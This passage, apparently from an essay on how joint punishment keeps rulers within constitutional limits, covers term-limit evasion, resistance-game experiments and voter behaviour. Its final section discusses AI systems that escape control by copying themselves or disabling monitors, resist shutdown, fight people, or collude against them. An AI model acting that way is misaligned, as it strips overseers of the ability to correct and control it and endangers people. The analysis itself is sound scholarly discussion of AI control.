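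This case fits both the citizens' account and the administrators' account. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told commanders to drag members out of the chamber. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. We can't easily separate these causes, because the crowds and the troops arrived at about the same time. Some officers may also have been thinking about whether they would be prosecuted later, which Dragu and Polborn's theory relies on. They had a precedent, since South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for a military coup and for the killing of protesters in 1980.

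### Presidents who want to stay

Coups and martial law are rare. Far more presidents try to stay in office past their last permitted term. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 leaders who held office from 2000 onwards. At least a third of those who reached the end of their prescribed time tried to stay.

None of the leaders who tried to stay past their term limits simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds sought an amendment. Others asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, replaced the whole constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, or installed a successor they hoped to control. Many attempts failed. Versteeg and colleagues found that widespread popular resistance was usually the reason, and that courts seldom stopped an attempt.

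The failures still vary widely. In Burkina Faso in October 2014, crowds burned the parliament on the day it was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he resigned the next day. In Nigeria in 2006, the Senate rejected an amendment that would have allowed Olusegun Obasanjo a third term. Colombia's court was the exception among the courts. It blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010, and he accepted the ruling.

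Burundi shows that even a rule as clear as a two-term limit can require someone to decide which terms count. The constitution allowed a president two terms by popular vote. Parliament had elected Pierre Nkurunziza to his first term in 2005, and in 2015 he argued that this term didn't count. The constitutional court agreed. He survived mass protests and an attempted coup and took a third term.

### Constitutions and rights on paper

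Larger samples give less detail about each case but guard against picking only the cases that suit a theory. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton identified 792 constitutional systems since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that more than half of constitutions end before they are twenty years old.

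Wars, regime changes and other crises make a constitution more likely to end. A flexible amendment procedure and a legitimate adoption process make that less likely. The study's counts are not direct evidence for its theory that crises have this effect by tempting executives to break the rules.

A constitution's age is also a poor measure of whether rulers obey it, because a constitution that everyone ignores can last a long time when nobody needs to replace it. By one account, the Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844 and stayed authoritarian under all of them. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship commissioned, outlasted the dictatorship and served a democracy.

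In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Versteeg asked more directly whether governments behave better after they write a right into the constitution. They found little sign of this for rights that people hold as individuals, such as free speech or protection from torture. They found more evidence of improvement for rights that people use through organisations, such as forming trade unions and political parties.

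Their explanation fits the rent strike in the 200-flat building. Someone the police have tortured usually faces the state alone, and each stranger can leave it to others to help. A union already has members, money and a way to call a strike. It also has a strong interest in its own survival, so it doesn't need to wait for strangers to get angry. Causation may partly run the other way, since countries with powerful unions are more likely to write union rights down. Even so, the pattern counts against a simple version of the coordination view, in which publishing a clear rule would be enough.

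### The rulers who never tried

All this evidence leaves out the transgressions that were deterred before anyone attempted them. Elkins and colleagues point out that an executive who expects others to contest a transgression may give up the idea altogether, in which case we see only an uneventful year.

Suppose 100 presidents reach their term limit. Thirty try to stay and 20 succeed, so resistance fails in two-thirds of the attempts. That rate leaves out any presidents who wanted to stay but didn't dare try. If all 70 who left wanted to stay, the limit stopped 80 of the 100 presidents who wanted to remain in office. If only 20 of the 70 wanted to stay, it stopped 30 of 50, and if none did, it stopped 10 of 30. The limit could therefore work anywhere from a third to four-fifths of the time, and the public record can't settle which because it doesn't show how many of the presidents who left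 wanted to stay.

Successful resistance is also misleading, because it occurs only after the threat of resistance has failed to deter the ruler. Yoon presumably thought he could win. If everyone had known beforehand that legislators would climb the fences and soldiers would be slow to carry out their orders, he would have had no reason to try, and there would have been no crisis to study.

One partial way round the problem is to look for detours, where leaders work around the rules instead of openly breaking them. Elkins and colleagues expect a leader who wants more power but fears strong enforcement to try amending the constitution, or getting a favourable reading of it, before setting it aside. The detours in the term-limit study therefore suggest that something made open defiance look risky.

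Another approach is to look for moments when the threat changes but the ruler's ambitions don't. If a president leaves the limits alone for years and attacks them soon after the opposition splits or the army's leadership changes, deterrence was probably part of the reason for the earlier restraint. Such moments are rare, though, and usually several things change at once, as they did in England in 1216. In a laboratory, researchers can change the threat on purpose and record every choice, including the choice not to transgress.

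## Will those who gain from a violation help to punish it?

In Weingast's account, the threat to a ruler depends partly on the group that shares the proceeds of a transgression. That group has to help the victim resist, even though it would gain by doing nothing. Researchers can put people in that position in an experiment and count how many help.

### The resistance game, played for money

Cason and Mui had 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia play the resistance game in groups of one leader and two responders. A leader earned 6 by keeping to the rules or 8 by wronging one responder. The other responder, who benefited from the violation, earned 9 by standing aside or 7 by helping to defeat the leader. The instructions avoided loaded words, so the leader chose a "square" of earnings and the responders chose X or Y.

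Some players met new partners every round, and others stayed in the same group for either 8 or 50 rounds. In a fourth arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups if it landed on 8. In some sessions, the responders could also tell each other which choice they intended to make. The leader couldn't see these messages, and nobody had to do what they had said.

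| Arrangement | Leaders transgressed, no messages | Leaders transgressed, with messages | Both resisted, no messages | Both resisted, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group until the die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

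These averages leave out the first 20 rounds of each session, when the players were still learning. The last two columns give the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both responders challenged.

If everyone had been selfish, leaders who met new partners every round would always have transgressed and beneficiaries would never have helped. The results without messages came close to that, but a few beneficiaries gave up 2 units to help a stranger they were unlikely to meet in the next round. Cason and Mui suppose that some people dislike seeing a leader profit from a transgression enough to give up some of their own earnings to stop it.

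The responders resisted together much more easily when the leader wronged both of them. Nearly half of all attempts to wrong both came in the first ten rounds, and both responders challenged 69 per cent of those early attempts. Leaders soon learned to pay one responder off, and after round ten more than 95 per cent of transgressions were divide-and-conquer. The main obstacle was therefore the beneficiary's interest in letting the transgression succeed, since the same responders often coordinated when neither had that interest.

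### Why repetition alone did so little

The sessions with the die test Weingast's argument fairly directly. A 7/8 chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, and his trigger strategies need a factor of only 0.25 with these payoffs, so there was an equilibrium without transgressions. But when players couldn't send messages, leaders transgressed 87.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly less than with new partners every round. Leaders in the 50-round groups did transgress significantly less often. But the three kinds of repeated game didn't differ significantly from one another, so we shouldn't make much of their order.

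Cason and Mui's explanation is that leaders retaliated. They looked at the 8-round games in which the leader transgressed at least six times. In nine of these, the leader began by paying one responder, the beneficiary, and only the beneficiary resisted. In eight of the nine, the leader then made the beneficiary the new victim. When both responders had resisted the first attempt, leaders did the same in 10 of 13 games. These counts come only from games that went badly for the responders, but a statistical analysis of all the repeated games also found that leaders were more likely to switch victims after a beneficiary resisted.

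To test whether fear of retaliation mattered, Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every round in six further sessions. A leader could see that the beneficiary had resisted, but couldn't identify that person in the next round. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent when the labels stayed fixed. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent, even though the players couldn't send messages.

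Shuffling the labels protected helpers from retaliation, but it also took away the reward for loyalty to the leader. A beneficiary who stood aside couldn't count on being the beneficiary again. If the transgressions continued, he would earn 9 in some rounds and 2 in others, an average of 5.5. If the leader kept to the rules, he would earn 8 in every round. Even a selfish beneficiary therefore had a reason to want the transgressions to stop. The experiment shows that people help more when they could easily be the next victim and the ruler can't single them out, but not how much of the increase came from each change.

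### What a promise to help achieved

Messages increased joint resistance in every arrangement. If we add together the attempts from all four, the results are these:

| Who said they would resist | Attempts | Attempts that both resisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 25 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 33 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 337 | 59% |

When both responders said they would resist, they succeeded in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the arrangement. When the beneficiary didn't promise to resist, they succeeded in under 4 per cent of cases in every arrangement. Victims said they would resist about 73 per cent of the time, but beneficiaries only about 32 per cent, so the victims usually lacked a willing partner.

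These promises worked because they helped victims find the beneficiaries who weren't selfish, even though a selfish beneficiary can't credibly promise to help. A selfish beneficiary earned 9 whether or not the victim challenged alone, so he gained nothing by lying, and one who wanted to resist had good reason to say so. A victim who heard no promise could avoid losing a unit on a hopeless challenge. With messages, only one responder resisted in 22 to 29 per cent of attempts, down from 28 to 42 per cent without them.

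In a 2010 working paper, *The Role of Solidarity and Reputation Building in Coordinating Collective Resistance*, Mary Rigdon and Doug Smith replicated the finding that messages reduce transgressions. Cason and Mui report that the paper's new treatments also gave more evidence that some responders care about more than their own earnings.

Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, let the responders write whatever they liked, as people can in real life, instead of sending only "X" or "Y". Successful joint resistance rose from 15 per cent with the restricted messages to 58 per cent. Being able to write freely mattered more than having several chances to state an intention. Victims started talking sooner and argued harder, while beneficiaries more often proposed giving in.

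All this depends on the ruler not seeing the messages. In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2006), Cason and Mui found that leaders who could see the messages used them to choose whom to wrong, which makes promising to help as dangerous as helping. They later gave the example of a Chinese rule, new in 2012, that required microblog users to register their real names with official documents before posting.

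The players in Weingast's theory are groups, and a group might decide less emotionally than a student alone. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, gave each role to a group instead of an individual. Leaders transgressed and responders resisted at the same rates as when individuals played, and messages again helped to deter transgressions. This makes the experiments more relevant to Weingast's theory, though a small group of students is still very different from a region or a social class.

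### Would the threat have deterred a careful leader?

In a single round, a 1/4 chance of joint resistance is enough to deter a risk-neutral leader from wronging one responder. We compared that threshold with the rates in the experiments using simple arithmetic; Cason and Mui do not report this comparison. Only one of the eight averages in the first table reaches the threshold, the 26.9 per cent in the sessions with messages and a random ending. The rate with shuffled labels, 24.8 per cent, falls just short. At the seven averages below the threshold, leaders could expect to earn more by transgressing than by keeping to the rules. At the lowest, 7.1 per cent, transgressing earned a leader 8 × 0.929, or about 7.4 units a round, compared with 6 for keeping to the rules.

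The sessions behind these averages differed widely. In the 50-round games with messages, responders jointly resisted 88.9 per cent of attempts in one session and an average of about 9 per cent in the other five. The rate was 25 per cent or more in nine of the 52 sessions in the table. Even with the same rules and payoffs, a few groups of players produced a strong threat while most produced a weak one, as we would expect in a game with several equilibria.

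The averages also understate how well resistance works, because leaders who meet it tend to stop transgressing. Imagine ten groups that each play 50 rounds. In five, the responders always resist, so the leader tries once and gives up. In the other five, they never resist, and the leader transgresses every round. Resistance would prevent almost half of the 500 possible transgressions, even though only 5 of the 255 attempts (2 per cent) met resistance.

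The experiments show signs of this. In the sessions with messages and a random ending, responders jointly resisted 33.0 per cent of attempts in the first three rounds of a game and 16.3 per cent in later rounds. In the 8-round games with messages, the rates were 26.4 and 11.3 per cent. A leader facing a new group therefore had a risk of joint resistance above the threshold, even though the average rate in the 8-round games was well below it.

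Many leaders tried anyway, which can make sense in a repeated game. Suppose some groups always resist and others never do, and a leader doesn't know which kind he has. If he tries once and the group resists, he loses 6 units. If it doesn't resist, he gains 2 units in that round and every later one.

| Length of the game | Chance of joint resistance needed to deter a first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 25% |
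| 8 rounds | 73% |
| 50 rounds | 94% |

Repetition gives the responders more reason to help each other, but it also gives the leader more reason to find out whether they will. Groups that can stop a ruler may therefore still have to show him that they can. In 30 of the 8-round games, the leader attempted at least one transgression but then kept to the rules for at least half of the rounds, including the last. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those 30. A real ruler may be more cautious, because he could lose his office or his life if an attempt failed, while these leaders lost one round's earnings and could start again.

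When responders could write freely, joint resistance reached 58 per cent. At that rate, with the payoffs of the earlier experiments, a leader who broke the rules would earn about 3.4 units on average, compared with 6 for keeping to them. This is the most encouraging laboratory result for Weingast's account, but it depended on private conversation as well as the resistance game's incentives.

The stakes were small. Players at Purdue typically took home between US$25 and US$40, and in at least one version of the game 10 units were worth a dollar, so a beneficiary who helped gave up 20 cents. People may be much less generous when they could lose a job or be shot. But the victims were strangers who had lost some points in an abstractly worded game, and people may take greater risks for neighbours whose suffering they can see. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about how often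 real beneficiaries would resist. The effects of retaliation and private messages seem more likely to hold outside the lab, because the experiments measured them by changing one thing at a time.

### When the beneficiaries are voters

In a democracy, a violation often benefits the governing party's supporters. If their president packs a court with loyalists, the opposition loses a protection and his supporters get more of the policies they want. They can punish him by voting for the other party, but they will then get more of the policies they dislike.

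Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured how readily Americans would make that sacrifice. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom took positions that violated a democratic principle. They then estimated how many votes a candidate lost by taking such a position, by comparing support for candidates who did and didn't take one.

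Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote overall, according to the estimates summarised in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026). But the loss was only about 3.5 points when the candidates came from different parties and held policies typical of those parties, as in most real elections. Voters also punished the other party's candidates far more readily than their own.

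In a two-candidate race, a candidate heading for 52 per cent who lost 3.5 points would finish with 48.5 and lose. A candidate heading for 54 per cent would still win with 50.5, so the violation would not unseat anyone in a reasonably safe seat. If the loss were 12 points, even a candidate heading for 60 per cent would be defeated. This kind of punishment therefore deters politicians mainly where elections are close. A leader who can make elections less close, for example by redrawing districts, also protects himself from voters who would punish him for doing so.

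Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, a 2017 special election in Montana for a seat in the House of Representatives. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding*, Graham discussed their conclusion that only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles above party and ideology.

A responder's help in the laboratory could decide whether the transgression failed, but a single vote almost never decides an election. Someone who votes against his own party gives up almost nothing in material terms, and a respondent choosing between invented candidates gives up nothing at all, so the low rate of punishment probably reflects what people want or believe more than a fear of what their own vote might lose them. Invented candidates may raise the rate, because respondents can appear principled at no loss to themselves, or lower it, because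 respondents haven't lived through a scandal that led the news for weeks.

### Excusing a breach and failing to see it

A voter who stays loyal to a candidate after a breach may recognize the breach but think lower taxes matter more. Or she may sincerely believe that the candidate did nothing undemocratic. She votes the same way in either case, so we can't tell from her vote which explanation is right.

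Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, studied people's perceptions directly. Earlier researchers had generally concluded that citizens deliberately trade democracy for policies they like. Krishnarajan argues that people can avoid this uncomfortable choice by adjusting their idea of what is democratic. If a politician breaks democratic rules in pursuit of a policy they support, they find ways to see the behaviour as acceptable. They also wrongly see something undemocratic in a politician who follows the rules while pursuing a policy they dislike. In *'Rationalising democracy'*, a short article about this work, Krishnarajan suggests that this may help explain why elected leaders so often violate democracy without losing votes.

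This is a serious problem for the coordination view, because each group is supposed to learn from a public rule what the others will regard as a breach. If B knows that the ruler has wronged A but prefers the money, the two groups still agree that there was a breach, and they could use that agreement to threaten the ruler jointly if B came to fear being next. But if B sincerely thinks that the ruler acted lawfully, B doesn't see A's loss as a warning about its own future. A may then mistake B's error for a betrayal and refuse to help B later. The consensus condition, that citizens can agree on when a government has crossed a limit, fails in this case even if the rule is clear.

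False alarms also make it harder for the opposition to get help against a real breach, because they make its protests less convincing. Suppose one in five of the government's unpopular acts is a real breach, and the opposition protests against 90 per cent of those. If it also protests against 10 per cent of the lawful acts, about 69 per cent of its protests are justified. If it protests against 60 per cent of the lawful acts, only about 27 per cent are justified, and a government supporter who dismisses every protest will usually be right.

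Surveys can't cleanly separate the two explanations either. Someone who calls a court-packing plan democratic may believe it, or may say so only to support his party, since he loses nothing by saying it to an interviewer. And someone who starts by making excuses may eventually believe them.

Other experiments that Topaz describes suggest that people's judgment depends on who benefits. In one, researchers varied which party held power in an imagined scenario. Respondents gave more support to policies that would erode democratic norms when their own party was in power, which the researchers called "democratic hypocrisy". The difference more than doubled when the researchers first asked respondents to list ways the other party threatened them. This fits the idea that higher stakes weaken constitutional limits, since people who fear their opponents have more reason to let their own side cheat.

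But Topaz also reports experiments in which voters of both parties penalised several specific violations. The parties' supporters differed most over laws requiring voters to show identification. They may disagree about whether such a law is a violation at all, since some may see it as a reasonable protection against fraud and others as a way to keep opponents from voting.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If partisans honestly don't recognise a breach, a ruling from a court they trust may help. But if their view of the court also depends on whom it rules against, its rulings may only convince each side that the court favours the other. If partisans recognise the breach and prefer to gain from it, more information won't change their minds, but lower stakes might, as might a credible prospect that the other party will soon hold the same powers.

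### When bystanders punish the defenders

In the resistance game, the ruler retaliates against people who help punish a violation. Topaz examines what happens if members of the public penalise them too. Suppose a president packs a court and the opposition organises boycotts and marches. Some people may not mind the appointments but resent the disruption, so the opposition loses more support over the protest than the president lost over the court-packing.

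Topaz builds this into an evolutionary game, in which people don't plan ahead but copy whatever behaviour seems to be doing well. They can *defend* democratic institutions, *disrupt* them, or be *non-punishers*, who leave disruptors unpunished and penalise those who confront them. Each behaviour's growth rate is its average payoff minus the population's average payoff, so behaviours that do better than average spread.

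The model gives defenders a generous advantage at the start, because they always beat disruptors if nobody else is present. But defenders do worse among non-punishers, because staying vigilant takes effort even when nobody is breaking the rules, and people who are always ready for a confrontation may become unpopular.

What happens next depends on how non-punishers fare against disruptors. In what Topaz calls the *exploitation regime*, disruptors do better than non-punishers and displace them. The three behaviours then replace one another in a cycle. Defenders drive out disruptors, non-punishers displace defenders once there seems to be little to defend against, and disruptors return because hardly anyone will stop them.

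Whether the circle continues depends on how quickly a rare behaviour grows or shrinks. Each behaviour has a shrinking rate, which applies when it is rare among the behaviour that beats it, and a growth rate, which applies when it is rare among the behaviour it beats. If the product of the three shrinking rates exceeds the product of the three growth rates, the swings become larger and each circuit takes longer. For example, if every shrinking rate is 2 and every growth rate is 1, each circuit eventually takes eight times as long as the last. If the product of the growth rates is larger, the population settles into a stable mixture of all three behaviours.

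In the *accommodation regime*, non-punishers can also spread among disruptors. Defenders then disappear if non-punishers have a large enough advantage there, which means an advantage of at least

bk / (k + a).

Here b is the defenders' advantage among disruptors, k is the disruptors' advantage among non-punishers, and a is the defenders' disadvantage among non-punishers. Each is the rate at which a behaviour grows or shrinks while it is still rare. If b is 3, k is 1 and a is 2, the threshold is 1. If the non-punishers' advantage is 1.5, defenders disappear and the population ends up with 60 per cent non-punishers and 40 per cent disruptors, even though defenders would beat disruptors if there were no non-punishers. If a fell to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 2 and some defenders would survive. In this model, making it easier to be a defender in quiet times can matter as much as helping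 defenders beat disruptors.

Topaz also simulated the exploitation regime in limited populations, where a behaviour vanishes when the last person using it switches. With 1,000 people who only copied each other, everyone became a defender in 73 per cent of runs, usually after the non-punishers had disappeared. When people occasionally adopted a behaviour at random, lost behaviours could return and disruption kept recurring. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors then held a majority between 19 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on population size and how often people switched at random. These figures come from one set of invented payoffs, so they aren't estimates for any country.

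There is some evidence that people punish those who do the right thing. Topaz cites experiments with sixteen groups of participants, who could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. In many groups, some people punished those who had contributed generously, and in some groups they did so often enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment would otherwise bring. Punishment of generous contributors was more severe where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker. So defending the rules may be least popular in the societies that most need people to do it.

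The political evidence is thinner. Studies have found that violent protest and very disruptive tactics can reduce support for a movement, and that uncivil televised debate lowers trust in politics. They don't show that the public penalises people who defend a constitution through lawsuits, criticism or peaceful marches. No one has directly tested Topaz's main assumption either, which is that the same people let rule-breakers off and penalise those who confront them. If different people do these two things, the defenders' disadvantage would have to come mostly from the time and effort that vigilance takes.

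## Could AI systems be held to rules by the threat of joint punishment?

In the resistance game, the ruler is whoever has the power to overstep a limit and something to gain by it. An AI system could be in that position if it worked unsupervised for long periods and had access to money, computers or weapons. It might transgress by copying itself onto machines it has no permission to use, or by disabling the software that monitors it. Those who could stop it include the company that built it, governments, its users and other AI systems. They could punish it by shutting it down, retraining it, or cutting off its money and computing power.

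Software already makes decisions that officials used to make. Mei and Broyde (2025) point out in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that algorithms allocate welfare, determine legal status and control access to housing, which they call "acts of rule". They argue that communities should be able to refuse such systems, and that individuals should have a constitutional right to resist those that intrude on their conscience. But an agency or a firm runs each of these systems, and people can sue it or vote out the politicians responsible. A system that pursues goals its developers don't want is a harder case.

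### Something to lose

The threat of shutdown deters a system only if it expects to be shut down for breaking the rules and counts that as a loss. A system that can plan and has a goal that takes years to achieve will take into account that a shutdown tomorrow would get in the way, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't fear death. The threat would not deter a system that cared only about finishing today's task, or one that was sure nobody would notice the breach.

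The threat would also mean little to a system that expected to be shut down whatever it did. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build their argument on this problem. Under current law an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or reprogram it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this whenever a better-behaved replacement is available, because a model whose goals overlap 80 per cent with its owner's is worth much more than one whose goals overlap 40 per cent. A fine or a criminal penalty can hardly make a model worse off if it already expects to be deleted.

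Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system values the freedom to pursue its goal at 100, and that a successful breach of the rules would secure this freedom for good. If the system has a 90 per cent chance of being replaced even when it behaves well, keeping to the rules is worth only 10 to it, and people can deter a breach only if they have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If the chance of replacement were 10 per cent, keeping to the rules would be worth 90, and a 10 per cent chance of stopping a breach would be enough. Like the system that is likely to be replaced anyway, King John had little to gain from keeping the charter in 1215, because a committee of barons could seize his castles.

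Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and AI systems as a game. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

| | People leave the AI systems alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems leave people alone | 3,000 each | AI systems 0, people 5,000 |
| AI systems attack | AI systems 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The model covers systems of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but could still defeat in a fight. People can switch off weaker systems, and a much stronger one would risk nothing by attacking.

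Salib and Goldstein doubt that the seemingly natural remedy, a promise not to delete AI systems, would work, because whatever it gives to AI systems it takes from people, who would be tempted to break it later. The promise is also fragile. Suppose that attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep AI systems working for them, people would have to give the systems 1,000 of this to make obedience as attractive as revolt. With only 2,999 left, people would do better to leave the AI systems alone, and the AI systems would then attack them.

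Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits, as corporations can. A court couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, since the loser of the war couldn't sue, but it could enforce one in which, say, an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

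This calculation leaves out discounting. If the two sides discount future payoffs heavily enough, no number of trades would keep the peace, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With a discount factor of d per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, they need only value a payoff next year at about 80 per cent of a payoff now. If they trade once a year, almost nobody would be patient enough. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade, and how soon, compared with what one of them could seize.

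Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side will attack if it is sure enough that the other is about to, which makes the game a stag hunt. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side in the long run, a one-in-six chance that the other side will trade is enough to make trading the better choice. If it is worth 5,500, the chance has to be two in three. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while people could still take everything the systems produce, because giving that up would be a believable sign that people mean to trade.

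Once an AI system has property, people can fine it or shut it out of a market, and can match the penalty to the breach. Salib and Goldstein would require systems to keep records of how they use computing power and forbid them to improve their own abilities without supervision. The penalty should depend on how much a breach would help the system escape control, since such a breach may do no immediate harm. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help, because it would still make an attack risky for the system.

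An AI system could use its property to become stronger and attack later, when people were bound to lose. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk, but argue that without rights such a system would attack at once. This follows from the payoffs they assume, which make attacking the better choice whatever the other side does. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape, and they mention others that might fit. If people and AI systems are already in a stag hunt, peace may be possible without rights, and granting rights could make people less safe.

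### Rivals as punishers

All AI systems act as a single player in that model. Several systems with different goals might restrain one another, as the groups in Weingast's theory restrain a ruler.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technology, has developed a proposal of this kind. Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024) updates a book on technologies for voluntary cooperation that she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. *Welcome New Players* (Foresight Institute), a chapter of the original book, argues that people's framework for cooperation must be able to handle many kinds of intelligence with many different goals. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, people would adapt their existing checks and balances to AI systems, using strong computer security and digital protocols that the systems would gradually come to operate within.

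The strongest case for this hope comes from Weingast's repeated game. If several companies' AI systems have similar power, and one of them escapes its limits and starts seizing data centres, the others have a selfish reason to cut it off, even if they care nothing for the people whose machines it took first. They need computing power too, and a rival that has taken half of the world's supply may soon be able to take the rest. People are then like group A, the victim, and the other AI systems are like group B, which helps because it expects to be next.

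The AI systems would also have to agree on what counts as a breach, and they might be better at this than people. Hadfield and Weingast's model of a boycott doesn't require the buyers to be human. Developers could build AI systems that consult an official register before they act, learn from the penalties others receive, and refuse to deal with a known violator. A million of them could read a ruling within seconds of its publication. But if AI systems took over most buying and selling and ignored each other's violations, a dishonest firm would face fewer boycotts than it does now.

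Joint punishment would work better with bright-line rules that other AI systems could check, such as "No AI system may run on unregistered hardware." A standard such as "No AI system may acquire undue influence" would be harder to enforce, because a clever violator could argue that its own influence was not undue.

AI systems may also come to need the law for their own purposes. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that they will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and with each other. A system whose plans depended on enforceable contracts would be worse off if a rival brought down the courts. But courts that enforced only the contracts of AI systems would serve it equally well.

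The people who would have to defend the rules also need to know them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that a small number of private firms are in effect writing a new constitution without input from citizens. This objection is about democracy, but it also matters for enforcement, because a government, a customer or a rival's AI system can't identify when to act on a limit that exists only in a company's internal documents.

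### A bargain without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the danger of superhuman AI, expect AI systems to join forces against people. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the book's online supplement, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This may work for a while, but it is unlikely to last once the sociopaths can seize the chest and share the treasure.

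Salib and Goldstein face this problem too. An AI system will sell people a vaccine for computing time only as long as it can't easily take the computers, and a court's judgment is worth nothing if AI systems control the court. They reply that even an AI system that could win a war would still have to compare the spoils with the gains from continued trade.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be greatest if people used AI systems to work out how to build a superintelligence that shared human goals. If the work succeeded, those systems would never have another chance to take control. In the resistance game, this would be their last round, with no future left to protect. They would also have strong reasons to look for ways to act together while they still could.

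The most serious objection is that AI systems might enforce rules among themselves that don't protect people, much as humans have respected one another's property without extending the same respect to dodos. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI system that robbed people wouldn't lose the trust of other AI systems, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief.

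In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a rule could ignore the peasants if the members of an elite could deter the seller by themselves. Likewise, a rule that protected every AI system and no human being would be public, stable and clear, and everyone needed to enforce it would support it. So AI systems could become very good at recognising and punishing breaches without making people any safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI systems will have ways to trust one another that people lack. Two systems might inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. People couldn't take part in these deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

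This would undermine the most important part of the hopeful argument, which is that the other AI systems would help people, if only out of fear of being next. A violator that could prove it would never turn on its partners would remove that fear. It could also credibly promise to share the proceeds, whereas a human ruler's partners would have to take his word for it.

Nobody knows whether AI systems will be able to inspect one another reliably. A system that wanted to deceive a rival could show it a harmless program and run a different one, and the rival would need access to the actual hardware to be sure. Inspection may be hard even between honest systems if neither people nor machines can reliably predict what a large model will do in a new situation. The two sides may therefore both be right, but about different periods. Rival AI systems could distrust one another enough to protect people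 for some years, until better inspection methods let them trust one another.

The comparison with hens also depends on people having nothing to offer that AI systems couldn't simply take. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can be worthwhile even with someone who is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either do research worth 100 or service ten machines, while a person can service one. Servicing a machine takes the AI system a tenth of an hour, in which it could have done research worth 10. It therefore gains by paying a person anything less than 10 to service the machine. If its research became twice as valuable, it could pay up to 20.

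But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument may not hold if the AI system wants the land and energy that keep the person alive. If it could put them to a use worth 15 an hour, more than the person's work is worth to it, it would do better to take them. Economists' usual examples of trade leave this possibility out because neither party is free to take the resources the other needs to live.

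People's remaining protection would be the damage they could do. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so each would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more than that. If the AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 72 per cent to them, and people could keep at most 28 per cent in peace. If the AI systems were 99 per cent certain to win and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, people could keep about 2 per cent. To keep this share high, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people prepare to disable the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since losing the chips might hurt AI systems more than people.

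*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, the abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, raises a more basic doubt about whether AI systems would want rules at all. People benefit from law because they are biased, forget things and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. An agent without these weaknesses has less reason to value the rule of law. That seems right for weaknesses of memory and attention, but it is less clear for conflicts of interest, since two perfectly informed systems can still want the same data centre and may need a rule to avoid fighting over it.

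### When the ruler needs no helpers

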